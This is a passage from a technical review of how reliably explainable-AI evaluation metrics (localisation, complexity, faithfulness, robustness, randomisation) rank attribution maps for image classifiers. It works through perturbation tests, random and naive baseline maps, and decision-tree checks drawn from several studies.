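The stability of a metric's rankings probably depends more on how it uses random draws than on the randomness itself. The Local Lipschitz Estimate takes the maximum of ten noisy copies and compares whole maps, so one unusual pixel has little influence. Faithfulness Correlation also relies on random draws, but its rankings are the least stable, so randomness alone can't explain stability.

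The Local Lipschitz Estimate has the best record on the small datasets. On MNIST it kept about 74% of its ranks under harmless noise and got worse in 75% to 79% of cases under damaging perturbations. But in the input test on ImageNet, its two damage values were at chance level. The noise may have been too weak for images on that scale. If it wasn't, the metric's success with small digits doesn't carry over to photographs. The published tables don't include the share of predictions that changed, which would help to settle this.

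Hedström and colleagues also tested whether metrics of the same family fail in similar ways by correlating the metrics' sets of four values. On every dataset, correlations were higher within families than between them. Earlier work that correlated raw scores had found little agreement, particularly among faithfulness metrics. Both findings can hold, because two metrics can be unstable in the same way and still prefer different explanations. However, the correlations varied widely within each group, and changing a single value can easily change a rank correlation based on only four.

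### Other network designs

The benchmark used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. To test whether the results depend on this architecture, Hedström and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN. Transformers split an image into patches and relate the patches to each other.

The tests covered the two complexity metrics and four localisation metrics: the Pointing-Game, Relevance Mass Accuracy, Top-K Intersection and Relevance Rank Accuracy. Top-K Intersection is the share of the K highest attributions that fall inside the mask. Relevance Rank Accuracy is the same share with K set to the number of pixels in the mask.

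Each metric had a similar profile on all three networks. Sparseness did better than entropy, as it had on the small datasets. The Pointing-Game did poorly, mainly because its scores seldom got worse under damaging perturbations. Relevance Mass Accuracy generally did better, and the other two localisation metrics did slightly better still.

On the small datasets, the Pointing-Game had beaten Relevance Mass Accuracy every time, so the order of these two metrics depends on the data even if it doesn't depend on the network. The Pointing-Game's score is also coarse, since it can only be 0 or 1. If damage pushes 30 of the 100 highest attributions outside the mask but leaves the highest one inside, Top-K Intersection falls from 1 to 0.7 while the Pointing-Game stays at 1.

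The experiment was small, ranking only two attribution methods at a time. All six metrics score a finished map without rerunning the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness, robustness or randomisation metrics, which do rerun the network and could depend more on its design.

### Satellite and aerial images

In 2025, Klotz and colleagues carried out the most detailed follow-up, testing ten metrics with five attribution methods: Occlusion, GradCAM, LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the image, while LRP and DeepLIFT pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer.

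The images came from three datasets. BigEarthNet has satellite images of ten European countries, in bands that include infrared. DeepGlobe has colour images of Thailand, Indonesia and India at half a metre per pixel. Five Billion Pixels covers parts of China. Klotz and colleagues used ResNets throughout, so the main changes from 2023 are the images and the metrics.

Four of the ten metrics also appeared in the 2023 benchmark. The MC values for 2025 are averages over the three datasets:

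| Metric | Family | MC, 2025 | MC, 2023 small datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0.79 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Average Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.68 | – |
| Efficient Model Parameter Randomisation | Randomisation | 0.68 | – |
| Complexity (entropy) | Complexity | 0.63 | 0.52–0.54 |
| Random Logit | Randomisation | 0.60 | 0.67–0.71 |
| IROF | Faithfulness | 0.60 | – |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.57 | 0.54–0.62 |
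| Faithfulness Estimate | Faithfulness | 0.56 | – |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Localisation | 0.52 | – |
| Top-K Intersection | Localisation | 0.51 | – |

Average Sensitivity works like Max-Sensitivity but uses the mean change instead of the largest. The efficient randomisation test measures how much the complexity of an explanation map rises when the network's weights are fully randomised. Faithfulness Estimate correlates attributions with the drop in the model's confidence when pixels are removed. IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) removes whole segments of the image, starting with the most important.

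In the study, the Local Lipschitz Estimate and the robustness family again did well. Unlike in 2023, entropy beat Sparseness on complexity. Top-K Intersection and Relevance Rank Accuracy, which had led the localisation family on ImageNet, came last. Random Logit also did worse than before. Each metric's MC was similar on all three datasets.

### When one class fills the picture

Klotz and colleagues attribute the poor localisation results to the content of the images. An aerial image may be forest from edge to edge, with no background like that in a photograph of a dog. The mask then includes every pixel, and Top-K Intersection is 1 for any map. In the input test on DeepGlobe, which has the fewest labels per image, both localisation metrics had high values under harmless noise and low values under damaging perturbations.

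The scores for random maps show how much a large mask can raise an explanation's Top-K Intersection score. On DeepGlobe, maps of random numbers averaged 0.59, compared with 0.74 for the best method, GradCAM. On BigEarthNet, random maps scored 0.47 and the five real methods scored between 0.48 and 0.50, which leaves little room for the score to fall when a perturbation is damaging.

Complexity metrics have a related weakness. They give better scores to concentrated maps, even though the evidence for a class that covers the whole image may be spread throughout it. For one image of a forest, Occlusion highlighted all the trees and scored 0.08 on Sparseness. LRP assigned most of the relevance to a small patch and scored 0.47, although Klotz and colleagues consider its map the more misleading of the two.

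Klotz and colleagues use the complexity metrics' preference for small patches to explain why these metrics also reacted weakly to damage on DeepGlobe. This preference biases a metric against some maps, but it doesn't by itself stop the score from changing when the map does. Klotz and colleagues worked with a modified version of the same software, so it would be worth checking whether their maps changed under the noise.

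### The faithfulness results

On BigEarthNet, Faithfulness Estimate had a damage IAC of 0.82 and a damage IEC of 0.28, while IROF had 1.0 and 0.01. Klotz and colleagues take the high IAC to mean that damage changed the scores little. But they also take a low damage IAC for localisation metrics to mean a lack of reaction. The second reading is correct because the damage IAC is a reversed value, so IROF's 1.0 is the strongest reaction possible. IROF's scores moved consistently but almost never got worse. The same happened with Max-Sensitivity on ImageNet.

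A mistake about whether high or low IROF values are good could be responsible. The paper's formula for IROF averages the share of the model's confidence that remains after each removal. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and then to 0, the shares are 1, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.5. If it falls only to 0.81 and then 0.72, the average is 0.9. A quick fall indicates a faithful map, so low values should be good, but the text describes high values as good. The error may be only in the printed formula. If it also affected the test, correcting it would raise the damage IEC from 0.01 to about 0.99 and IROF's MC in that test by about 0.25, which is more than IROF's gap to the Local Lipschitz Estimate in the overall table.

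The result also depends on the metric's settings. IROF's MC on BigEarthNet ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across different removal orders and fill values.

### Reliable metrics that reward random maps

Klotz and colleagues then used the metrics to compare the attribution methods, with random maps as a baseline. They rescaled the scores so that higher is always better. Average Sensitivity, joint second for reliability, gave the random maps 0.84 on DeepGlobe, while no real method scored above 0.69. Random Logit gave the random maps the highest score on every dataset, between 0.96 and 0.98. Its formula gives higher scores to maps that differ between classes, and two maps of unrelated random numbers don't resemble each other.

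Even the Local Lipschitz Estimate ranked random maps (0.78) above two real methods, LIME (0.56) and Occlusion (0.43), on DeepGlobe. A high MC therefore doesn't mean that a metric can be used to identify a worthless explanation, and it doesn't replace testing the metric on cases with a known answer.

To choose an attribution method, Klotz and colleagues averaged the scores from the most reliable metric in each family. GradCAM came first, as it had when they averaged all ten metrics. Using only the selected metrics widened the gaps between methods, moving DeepLIFT up and LIME and the random maps down, which made the worst candidates easier to reject.

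The recommendations are to use robustness and randomisation metrics, to be cautious with faithfulness metrics, and to use localisation metrics only where accurate pixel-level masks exist. Given the scores for random maps, anyone following this advice should include a random baseline and at least one metric that ranks it low. Both faithfulness metrics did this on all three datasets, scoring the random maps below every real method.

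### Text, tables, time series and medical data

All the published results come from images. Eiras-Franco and colleagues used the same tests in 2025 to evaluate their correction for three existing metrics, again on fMNIST and ImageNet. The experiments included with the MetaQuantus software use only the four image datasets from the original paper, according to PyPI.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested metrics with both harmless and damaging perturbations on text, tables, time series or medical data. Researchers do use the metrics on such data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied five of them to 32 datasets to compare LIME, SHAP and Feature Ablation, which removes or replaces one feature at a time. They did not test the metrics themselves.

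Pereira and colleagues applied Pixel-Flipping, an image metric, to tables by reshaping each row into the format of an image, so that the code could treat each column as a pixel. This preserves the calculation, but nobody has shown that the metric is as stable on a row with 4 columns as on an image with thousands of pixels. With so few features, replacing one can change the prediction completely.

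*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) lists the metrics available in each toolkit. Quantus, the library that supplied the metrics for the 2023 benchmark, includes Pixel-Flipping, Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate. A metric's inclusion in a toolkit doesn't show that anyone has tested how its scores respond to noise in a heart trace or a sensor reading.

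Some of the image results should carry over to tabular data because they follow from the formulas. For example, Max-Sensitivity will look better whenever damage makes the input larger, for both images and tables. Others have no equivalent there. Pereira and colleagues left out localisation metrics because a table has no regions to draw a mask around. A decision tree has no network weights to multiply by noise, so the weight test would need a new kind of perturbation. The MC values shouldn't be carried over, since they already differ between digits and photographs.

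## Separating the metric's fault from the explanation's

A bad result in a perturbation test may not be the metric's fault, because the metric scores a new explanation map after every perturbation. Harmless noise may change the map itself. After damage, the new map may explain the damaged network as well as the old map explained the intact one.

### When harmless noise changes the map

An Integrated Gradients map can change much more than the image it explains. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, added random noise to 100 ImageNet photographs, 50 times each, and compared the relative changes in map and image. With the worst noise samples, the map changed 19 to 134 times as much as the image, depending on the network. At a ratio of 19, a 1% change in the image comes with a 19% change in the map.

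They also searched for the noise that changed the map most without changing the predicted class. For this noise, the ratio was between 41 and 117. The label rule classes such noise as harmless, yet it would be correct for a metric to give the new map a different score. This is a worst case, and the noise could reach 0.1 per pixel, compared with 0.001 in the 2023 paper's example of harmless noise, so the maps in the 2023 benchmark probably changed much less.

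Another paper, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, finds Integrated Gradients stable, with a stability score of 0.9921 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That score corresponds to an average drift of 0.008. But if the drift is an ordinary distance between attribution maps, it depends on their scale. Multiplying every attribution by 100 would then raise the drift to 0.8 and lower the score to 0.56, even though the explanation would be the same.

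The scale of the attribution values affects the ImageNet results too. On one network, Myana and colleagues' own attribution method was about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients by their version of Max-Sensitivity, but only 28 times as stable by the measure that adjusts for scale. Hedström and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each map by its root mean square, which turns (5, 3, 1, 0) into (1.69, 1.01, 0.34, 0).

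Even a real change in the map may not be the attribution method's fault. For path-based methods like Integrated Gradients, Myana and colleagues split the change into two parts. The first comes from the change in the model's output along the path, which a faithful method should reflect. The second comes from changes in the slopes, which move credit between features. This second part contains noise, but a method can't just remove it because it also contains the information needed to distinguish features.

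The network itself may also be fragile. In one example from *Rethinking Robustness*, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. The paper therefore compares maps only between inputs that are close together and have similar logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for the predicted class. It trains a separate image generator for each photograph to produce such inputs.

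A tester can get some of the same benefit by discarding noisy copies whose logit moved too far. This doesn't require computing new maps, but the tester has to choose how far is too far. Even an unchanged logit doesn't guarantee that the correct explanation stayed the same. In the three-feature model with score 2a + b − c, the inputs (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) both score 2.3, but their Input×Gradient maps are (2.0, 0.5, −0.2) and (1.8, 0.7, −0.2).

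### Tracing a change in the score

Three measurements show where a change in the score came from:

1. Score the old map again with nothing changed. Any difference comes from the metric's own random draws.
2. Perturb the input or the weights, but score the old map. Any further difference comes from the metric's direct use of the input or the model.
3. Compute and score a new map, as in the ordinary test. The rest of the difference comes from the change in the map.

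If the typical change in score is 0.040, 0.042 and 0.045 in the three measurements, nearly all of the change comes from the metric's random draws. If the typical changes are 0, 0.002 and 0.050, nearly all of the change comes from the map. The two extra measurements take little compute because they reuse a map that the tester already has.

If the second and third measurements agree exactly for every image, a software error may have kept the code from computing new maps, as may have happened in the 2023 input test.

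These measurements are unnecessary for complexity metrics, because their scores can't change unless the map does. When entropy scores change too much under harmless weight noise, the cause must therefore be changes in the maps. Localisation scores also can't change unless the map does, as long as the mask stays fixed.

A metric can magnify a small change in the map. If the two highest attributions are 0.51 inside the mask and 0.50 outside it, a shift of 0.02 between them lowers the Pointing-Game score from 1 to 0. The tester should compare the change in the score with the change in the map before concluding that the map is at fault.

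A faithfulness metric's score can change sharply even when the attribution map stays the same. Klotz and colleagues describe this problem with Faithfulness Estimate on satellite images, where the evidence for a class often repeats across the scene. Removing a few pixels then hardly changes the prediction, and the correlation between the attributions and the drops in confidence becomes numerically unstable. For example, suppose four groups of pixels have attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0. The correlation is 1. If slight noise reverses the order of those drops, the correlation becomes −1, which is the metric's fault because the attributions have not changed.

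### A broken model can have a faithful explanation

Damage raises a more serious objection. If the attribution method correctly explains the broken model, a faithfulness score should stay high.

Suppose weight noise changes the four-pixel model's class A weights from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 4, 0) and its class B weights from (1, 2, 3, 0) to (3, 4, 3, 0). Class A now scores 8 and class B scores 10, so the prediction flips and the noise counts as damage. Input×Gradient returns (1, 3, 4, 0) for class A, which is exactly right for the damaged model.

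| Model | Map made for | Faithfulness Correlation (high is better) | Pixel-Flipping area (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact model | 1 | 9.5 |
| Damaged | Damaged model | 1 | 9.0 |
| Damaged | Intact model | 0 | 15.0 |
| Intact | Damaged model | 0 | 17.5 |

The ordinary test compares only the top two rows. Faithfulness Correlation doesn't get worse, and Pixel-Flipping even improves slightly because the class A score started lower, so both metrics would count as underreacting. But when a map is tested on a model it wasn't made for, both metrics give much worse scores, as they should.

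In a real network, the attribution method only approximates what the network does. It may approximate a scrambled network less well, so the scores may fall after damage. This drop isn't guaranteed, and it would be a finding about the attribution method on one particular broken network.

The objection affects some families of metrics more than others. A localisation mask stays on the object when the network breaks, and a scrambled network is unlikely to rely on the object, so even a faithful map should usually score worse. Complexity metrics have no such fixed standard, because attributions for a broken network may become more spread out or more concentrated.

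### The assumption of an ideal metric

Hedström and colleagues answer part of this objection in an appendix. The damage IEC assumes that the original score is already near its upper limit, which they justify by imagining an ideal metric that measures the true quality of an attribution method. They don't expect real metrics to come near 1. They note that a claim about any particular metric would need its own proof, but they don't provide proofs for the ten metrics in their benchmark.

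Their caution is a fair warning against demanding a perfect value, but it doesn't answer the objection. The quality of an explanation of the intact model is separate from the quality of an explanation of the broken one, and both can be at the upper limit, as they are in the four-pixel example. Faithfulness Correlation is exact in that example, and its damage IEC of 0 is not due to random variation.

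The assumption is reasonable for localisation with small, accurate masks. For faithfulness, a low damage IEC is weak evidence against a metric until the tester has also scored the old map on the damaged model. The damage IAC has the same weakness, since equally good explanations of two different models can get the same scores.

### Changing the map directly

A more direct test keeps the input and the model fixed, replaces the attribution map with a worse one, and scores both maps with the same settings and any random draws the metric uses. The tester then counts how often the replacement scores worse. Because the model never changes, a faithful explanation of a broken model can't confuse the result.

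Hedström and colleagues avoid changing maps because nobody can verify the size of such a change. This is a good reason not to rely on small edits, but it matters much less when the replacement map contains no information about the model. A random ordering of four pixels has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the correct one, while for a photograph with 50,000 pixels the chance is negligible.

This test also exposes metrics that ignore the explanation. The invented metric that returns the model's probability plus a fixed bonus would give the same scores if we replaced the maps with random numbers but kept each method's name.

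Robustness and randomisation metrics need a slightly different set-up because they compute further maps themselves. The tester has to replace the whole attribution method with one that returns the bad map each time. If that method always returns the same map, its Max-Sensitivity is rightly 0, the best possible score, but its Model Parameter Randomisation score is a correlation of 1, the worst possible.

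### Random maps

The simplest replacement is a map of random numbers. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) compares real attribution methods with a random choice of pixels and finds that existing metrics often fail to distinguish the two.

One of these metrics takes the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of pixels, crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains them, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. On every network tested except ViT, it couldn't clearly separate a random choice of pixels from the real methods. The cropping is probably the cause. In a 224 by 224 image, 10% is about 5,000 pixels. Scattered at random, they reach nearly to every edge, so the crop is almost the whole image and the prediction stays the same.

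A metric can also pass this test for the wrong reason. A map of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a Gini index of about 0.33, while the real maps in Myana and colleagues' ImageNet experiments averaged between 0.58 and 0.93. Sparseness would correctly give the random map a worse score, but only because its values are more evenly spread, since the metric doesn't measure whether the credit is in the right place.

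### Scrambled maps

Scrambling removes that clue because it keeps every value in the real map but moves each one to a random position. Myana and colleagues note that scrambling doesn't change entropy or the Gini index, because both ignore position. It also doesn't change the entropy of the map's histogram, which counts how many pixels have each shade of grey.

For example, a map of four by four pixels with 1 everywhere in the left half and 0 in the right half has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a Gini index of 0.5. Rearranging the values into a chessboard pattern changes neither number, but it removes any evidence about which part of the image the model used. No metric computed from the values without their positions can detect that loss.

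Myana and colleagues propose a noise measure that does use position. It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and estimates how much of the variation has no spatial pattern. In the example, the estimated noise variance is 0 for the half-and-half map and 1.78 for the chessboard. But it would also be 0 if the block of ones moved to the right half, so a map with no estimated noise can still be wrong. Myana and colleagues advise using it alongside faithfulness and localisation metrics.

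The same problem appears without scrambling. On ViT, the attribution method IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights features by their squared slopes, had the highest Gini index of six methods, at 0.93, but the lowest overlap with object outlines, at 0.007. Myana and colleagues' method had an overlap of 0.120. IDGI had put much of its credit on a few isolated pixels. Outlines are an imperfect standard, but the gap shows how little can be inferred about location from a concentration score.

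A scrambled map gives a useful baseline for localisation metrics. If the mask covers 35% of the image, the scrambled map will on average have 35% of its attribution inside the mask and will score a hit in the Pointing-Game 35% of the time. A real map that scores 0.38 is therefore only slightly better than a scrambled one.

Faithfulness metrics are harder to test this way, because scrambling also changes the shape of what they remove. A real map often marks a compact region, which scrambling breaks into scattered dots. Deleting dots all over a photograph can ruin its texture and lower the model's confidence more than deleting one region, which would make the scrambled map look more faithful. One way to avoid this is to swap maps between images of different classes. A swapped map keeps a natural shape and a realistic spread of values, although two objects in the centre of their photographs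 may still have similar maps.

### Naive maps

Naive maps follow a simple rule that ignores the image, and a tester can choose the rule to exploit a particular metric. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used three of them to test metrics for class activation maps, the family of attribution methods that includes GradCAM:

- every pixel gets a random value between 0 and 1,
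- every pixel gets 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1,
- every pixel gets 1, except for one pixel at 0.

The odd pixels presumably keep the usual rescaling to between 0 and 1 from changing the rest of the map. Domeniconi and colleagues compared the naive maps with maps from real methods, including GradCAM++ and LayerCAM, on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny).

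| Metric | What it measures | Did the 0.5 map fool it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | Confidence lost when the image is multiplied by the map | Yes |
| ADCC | Combination of Average Drop, Coherency and Complexity | Yes |
| ROAD | Difference between removing the least and the most important pixels first | No |
| ARCC | ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop | No |

The 0.5 map scored similarly to real methods on Average Drop and ADCC, but all three naive maps scored low on ROAD and ARCC.

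Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, and a network can often still recognise the object, so Average Drop is small. A map of ones leaves the photograph unchanged and gets the best possible Average Drop.

ADCC was meant to close this loophole. Its Complexity component, which differs from the entropy metric of the same name, is in effect the average value of the map and penalises a map of ones. Its Coherency component is the correlation between the map and a new map computed after masking the image. ADCC combines the three as a harmonic mean, which is low if any part is low:

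ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

A map of ones has a Complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to 0. The 0.5 map has a Complexity of 0.5. If the odd pixels stay in place, its Coherency is 1, because the map is then the same every time. If darkening the image doesn't lower the model's confidence, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, even though the map contains no information about the image.

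ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels in both orders and fills the gaps by blending in the surrounding pixels. Nearly all the pixels in the 0.5 map are tied, so both orders are arbitrary and the difference between their results should be close to 0. If the ROAD score is 0.05, ARCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 20) = 0.13.

ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so it misses changes to their attributions that preserve that order. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a GradCAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which turns 0.01 into 0.56 and makes most of the image light up. The order didn't change, so ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Pixel-Flipping and the insertion and deletion metrics in Myana and colleagues' study also depend only on order. Ignoring the sizes of the attributions is a fault only if people will read the sizes as well as the order.

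ARCC's reaction doesn't prove that it measures those sizes correctly, because it penalises any broad map, as the complexity metrics do, including a correct map of a forest that fills the photograph.

Domeniconi and colleagues also tested the metrics against known correct maps, using coloured shapes on backgrounds that gave no clue to the class. ARCC correlated best with the correct maps and Average Drop worst. On FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial birds, ARCC and ROAD were about level and Average Drop was again last. Average Drop was also the metric that naive maps fooled most easily, which supports using naive maps as a quick first check. Naive maps can't show whether a metric would rank the better of two plausible maps higher, because testing that requires a model whose workings are known.

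### Matching results to causes

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The score changes when the same map is scored again with nothing perturbed | The metric's random draws |
| Under harmless noise, the score changes even with the old map | The metric reacts directly to the input or the model |
| Under harmless noise, the score changes only with a new map, and the map changed a lot | An unstable attribution method or network |
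| Under harmless noise, the score changes only with a new map, but the map hardly changed | The metric magnifies small differences |
| After damage, the score gets worse with the old map but not with a new one | The new map is faithful to the broken model, and the metric works |
| Random maps score worse than real ones, but scrambled maps score the same | The metric measures the spread of values and ignores their position |
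| A naive map scores as well as real ones | The metric rewards something other than a correct explanation |
| The score gets worse after damage, but replacing the map never changes it | The metric follows the model and ignores the explanation |

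## Checking metrics on cases with a known answer

Replacing a real map with a scrambled or random one shows whether a metric scores good explanations above worthless ones, but not what score either should get. To know that, a tester needs a case with a known answer, such as a model simple enough to read or an explanation that is pure noise.

*Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, December 2024) proposes one test of each kind for robustness metrics and applies both to Max-Sensitivity and Average Sensitivity.

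### A perfect explanation and a random one

The Perfect Explanation Test uses a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. For images, each question is about the brightness of one pixel. The pixels on the path to the prediction make up the explanation. Each pixel's score is how much its question reduced impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at that point.

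The images came from TXUXIv3, an artificial dataset of circles, squares and crosses on textured backgrounds, with 50,000 images for training and 2,000 for validation. The tree had 64,337 nodes and predicted a number that a formula computes from the shapes, with an average error of only 0.033. Since the explanation comes straight from the tree, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected a correct robustness metric to give a score of 0, which means perfect stability.

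The Random Output Test, by contrast, replaces the explanation with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prediction with a random number between 0 and 1. Nothing about such an explanation is stable, so the metric was expected to give a score of 1.

| Test | Metric | Expected | Measured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Explanation | Max-Sensitivity | 0 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
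| Perfect Explanation | Average Sensitivity | 0 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Random Output | Max-Sensitivity | 1 | 0.011 ± 0.003 | 0.011 to 0.011 |
| Random Output | Average Sensitivity | 1 | 0.010 ± 0.003 | 0.010 to 0.011 |

Both metrics passed the first test and failed the second. Someone who saw a score of 0.011 for an unfamiliar attribution method would probably conclude that its explanations were almost perfectly stable. (The paper's conclusion prints this value as 0.11, which is a slip.)

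### How near to zero is 0.011?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that both metrics miss the instability because they define a neighbourhood to include only cases close to the original. I doubt this is the cause, because two freshly drawn random maps differ as much for neighbouring images as for distant ones.

The pixel scale is a more likely cause. Two unrelated maps of standard Gaussian numbers have a root-mean-square difference of about 1.41 per pixel. Quantus, the library the same group used in an earlier study, divides the change in the map by the magnitude of the image's pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, with a typical value of 128, the score is 1.41/128, or 0.011, which matches the measured value.

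The other figures also fit this explanation. Random maps with thousands of pixels are all about equally far apart, so the largest change and the average change should be almost the same, as they were. The scores varied between images by about a quarter of their value. Random maps of this size would cause a variation of only about 0.5%, but dividing by the size of each image, which differs between dark and bright images, could easily cause the rest.

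Other versions of Max-Sensitivity would give the same random maps very different scores. *DocXEval*, which still used both metrics in October 2026, defines them without dividing by the size of the image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) scales every map to unit norm and then records the largest change in any single pixel over 50 noisy copies. These are the approximate scores that each formula gives for random maps of 128 by 128 pixels:

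| Version of Max-Sensitivity | Score for random maps |
|---|---|
| Change in the map, not divided by anything | 181 |
| Divided by image size, brightness from 0 to 1 | 2.8 |
| Divided by image size, brightness from 0 to 255 | 0.011 |
| Maps scaled to unit length, largest change in one pixel | 0.05 |

None of these scores is 1, the value expected in the test. Max-Sensitivity has no upper limit, so no fixed score represents complete instability. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do say that the expected value depends on the metric and needs careful analysis. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that sensitivity scores are also hard to compare between attribution methods, because each method's explanations may have a different range.

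The test is still a useful warning against reading these scores as if they ran from 0 to 1. Scoring random maps with one's own images and settings takes little work and shows what score total instability produces.

### The perfect score is also hard to interpret

If the pixels did run from 0 to 255, the Perfect Explanation Test was easy to pass. A 128 by 128 image would then have a norm of about 16,000. Suppose the tree's map has norm 1 and noise replaces it with a map of the same norm that highlights entirely different pixels. The map changes by 1.41, and dividing that by 16,000 gives a score of about 0.0001, which rounds to 0.000.

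A correct explanation of a decision tree doesn't have to be stable, either. Suppose the first question is whether pixel one is brighter than 0.5. If it is, the next question is about pixel two; if not, it is about pixel three. If noise lowers pixel one from 0.51 to 0.49, the path changes, and so does the correct explanation. A score of 0 is therefore correct only when the noise doesn't change the path.

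*What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes a similar problem with limiting local stability, a metric much like the Local Lipschitz Estimate. A strict limit makes explanations insensitive to all small perturbations, including those that change the prediction.

### Why the same metrics did well in 2023

Robustness metrics had the highest average MC in the 2023 benchmark despite failing on random explanations. Both results are possible because MC does not depend on the scale of a metric's scores. Dividing every score by 255 would leave MC unchanged but would turn a score of 2.8 for random maps into 0.011. A metric can therefore react consistently to perturbations even if its raw scores mean little to a reader.

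The two studies also differ in what the metrics scored. The 2023 benchmark used working attribution methods, whereas the Random Output Test removes the attribution method. The test also randomises the prediction, but this should not affect Max-Sensitivity, whose formula uses only the maps and the image.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Dividing by the size of the image may explain why the random maps scored so low in 2024, and it probably also kept Max-Sensitivity from detecting the damage in the 2023 input test.

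Both metrics scored the random explanation worse than the perfect one, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. If the goal is only to rank attribution methods, that order matters more than the distance from 1. Klotz and colleagues found that on aerial images, Average Sensitivity rated random maps as more stable than those of every real method, which is more worrying for ranking.

### Faithfulness metrics on decision trees

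Earlier in 2024, *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau et al.) had used decision trees to test four faithfulness metrics. Two were the correlation metrics Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate. The third, Region Perturbation, removes regions in order of importance and averages the fall in the output. The fourth, Infidelity, is the squared difference between the change in output predicted by the map and the actual change.

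One tree was trained on shapes against a black background and another on TXUXIv3, with 50,000 training images and 2,000 validation images each. The trees predicted the labels poorly, with average errors of about 0.26, but this doesn't matter for the test.

| Metric | Score expected for a perfect explanation | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
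| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

No metric returned the expected score. Infidelity scores also varied between images, from 0 to 481 on the black backgrounds and from 3 to 48 billion on the textured ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that current faithfulness metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

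They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to unfamiliar images. Blacking out part of a black background leaves an ordinary picture, but a black patch on a texture is unlike anything in the training data. This explanation is plausible for the two correlation metrics, though the trees differ too. It doesn't apply to Region Perturbation, whose score rose slightly.

They also point to a problem with models that have a catch-all class for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. Removing pixels from an image in that class usually produces another image in the same class, so the prediction hardly changes whichever pixels the explanation marks as important.

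### The answer key can be wrong for the metric

Some of the expected scores are doubtful. Region Perturbation measures the average fall in the model's output, and there is no reason it should be 1. In the four-pixel example, removing pixels in the correct order takes the output from 9 to 4, 1, 0 and 0. The falls are 0, 5, 8, 9 and 9, with an average of 6.2. If the output is a probability that starts at 0.6, even the best explanation can't reach 1.

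Faithfulness Correlation has a subtler problem. Suppose a tree first splits on pixel one. If that pixel is bright, the tree splits on pixel two and outputs 0.8 for bright or 0.2 for dark. If pixel one is dark, it splits on pixel three and outputs 0.8 for bright or 0.1 for dark.

For an image with three bright pixels, the path uses pixels one and two and leads to the answer 0.8. Suppose the first question separated the training images best, so that the path explanation is (3, 1, 0). Blacking out pixel one sends the image to the question about pixel three, which also leads to 0.8. Blacking out pixel two lowers the answer to 0.2, and blacking out pixel three does not change it. The drops in the answer are (0, 0.6, 0), and their correlation with the explanation is −0.19.

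The path explanation correctly lists the tests that the tree applied, and Faithfulness Correlation correctly measures the effect of changing one pixel. A low score on a tree could therefore come from a bad metric, or from a good metric applied to an explanation that describes something other than what the metric measures.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026), which presents a new attribution method, makes a similar objection to OpenXAI, a benchmark that takes the coefficients of a logistic regression as the true explanation. These coefficients are the same for every input, so the benchmark favours methods such as Gradient and LIME that can recover them exactly. By that standard, when pixel two of the four-pixel example is black, Gradient gets a perfect score and Input×Gradient gets a lower one because it gives that pixel 0.

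### Testing preferences instead of exact scores

Researchers can avoid the problem of expected scores by checking only whether a metric gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds on a measure called diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which the metric does this. If a metric gets 80 of 100 pairs right, its diagnosticity is 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, whatever the scale of the scores.

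The paper extends this measure from feature attributions to explanations written in ordinary language. Its method edits the model so that one explanation in each pair is known to be more faithful than the other. This lets testers check metrics on models far more complex than a decision tree, but they have to trust that the edit changed the model's reasoning as intended.

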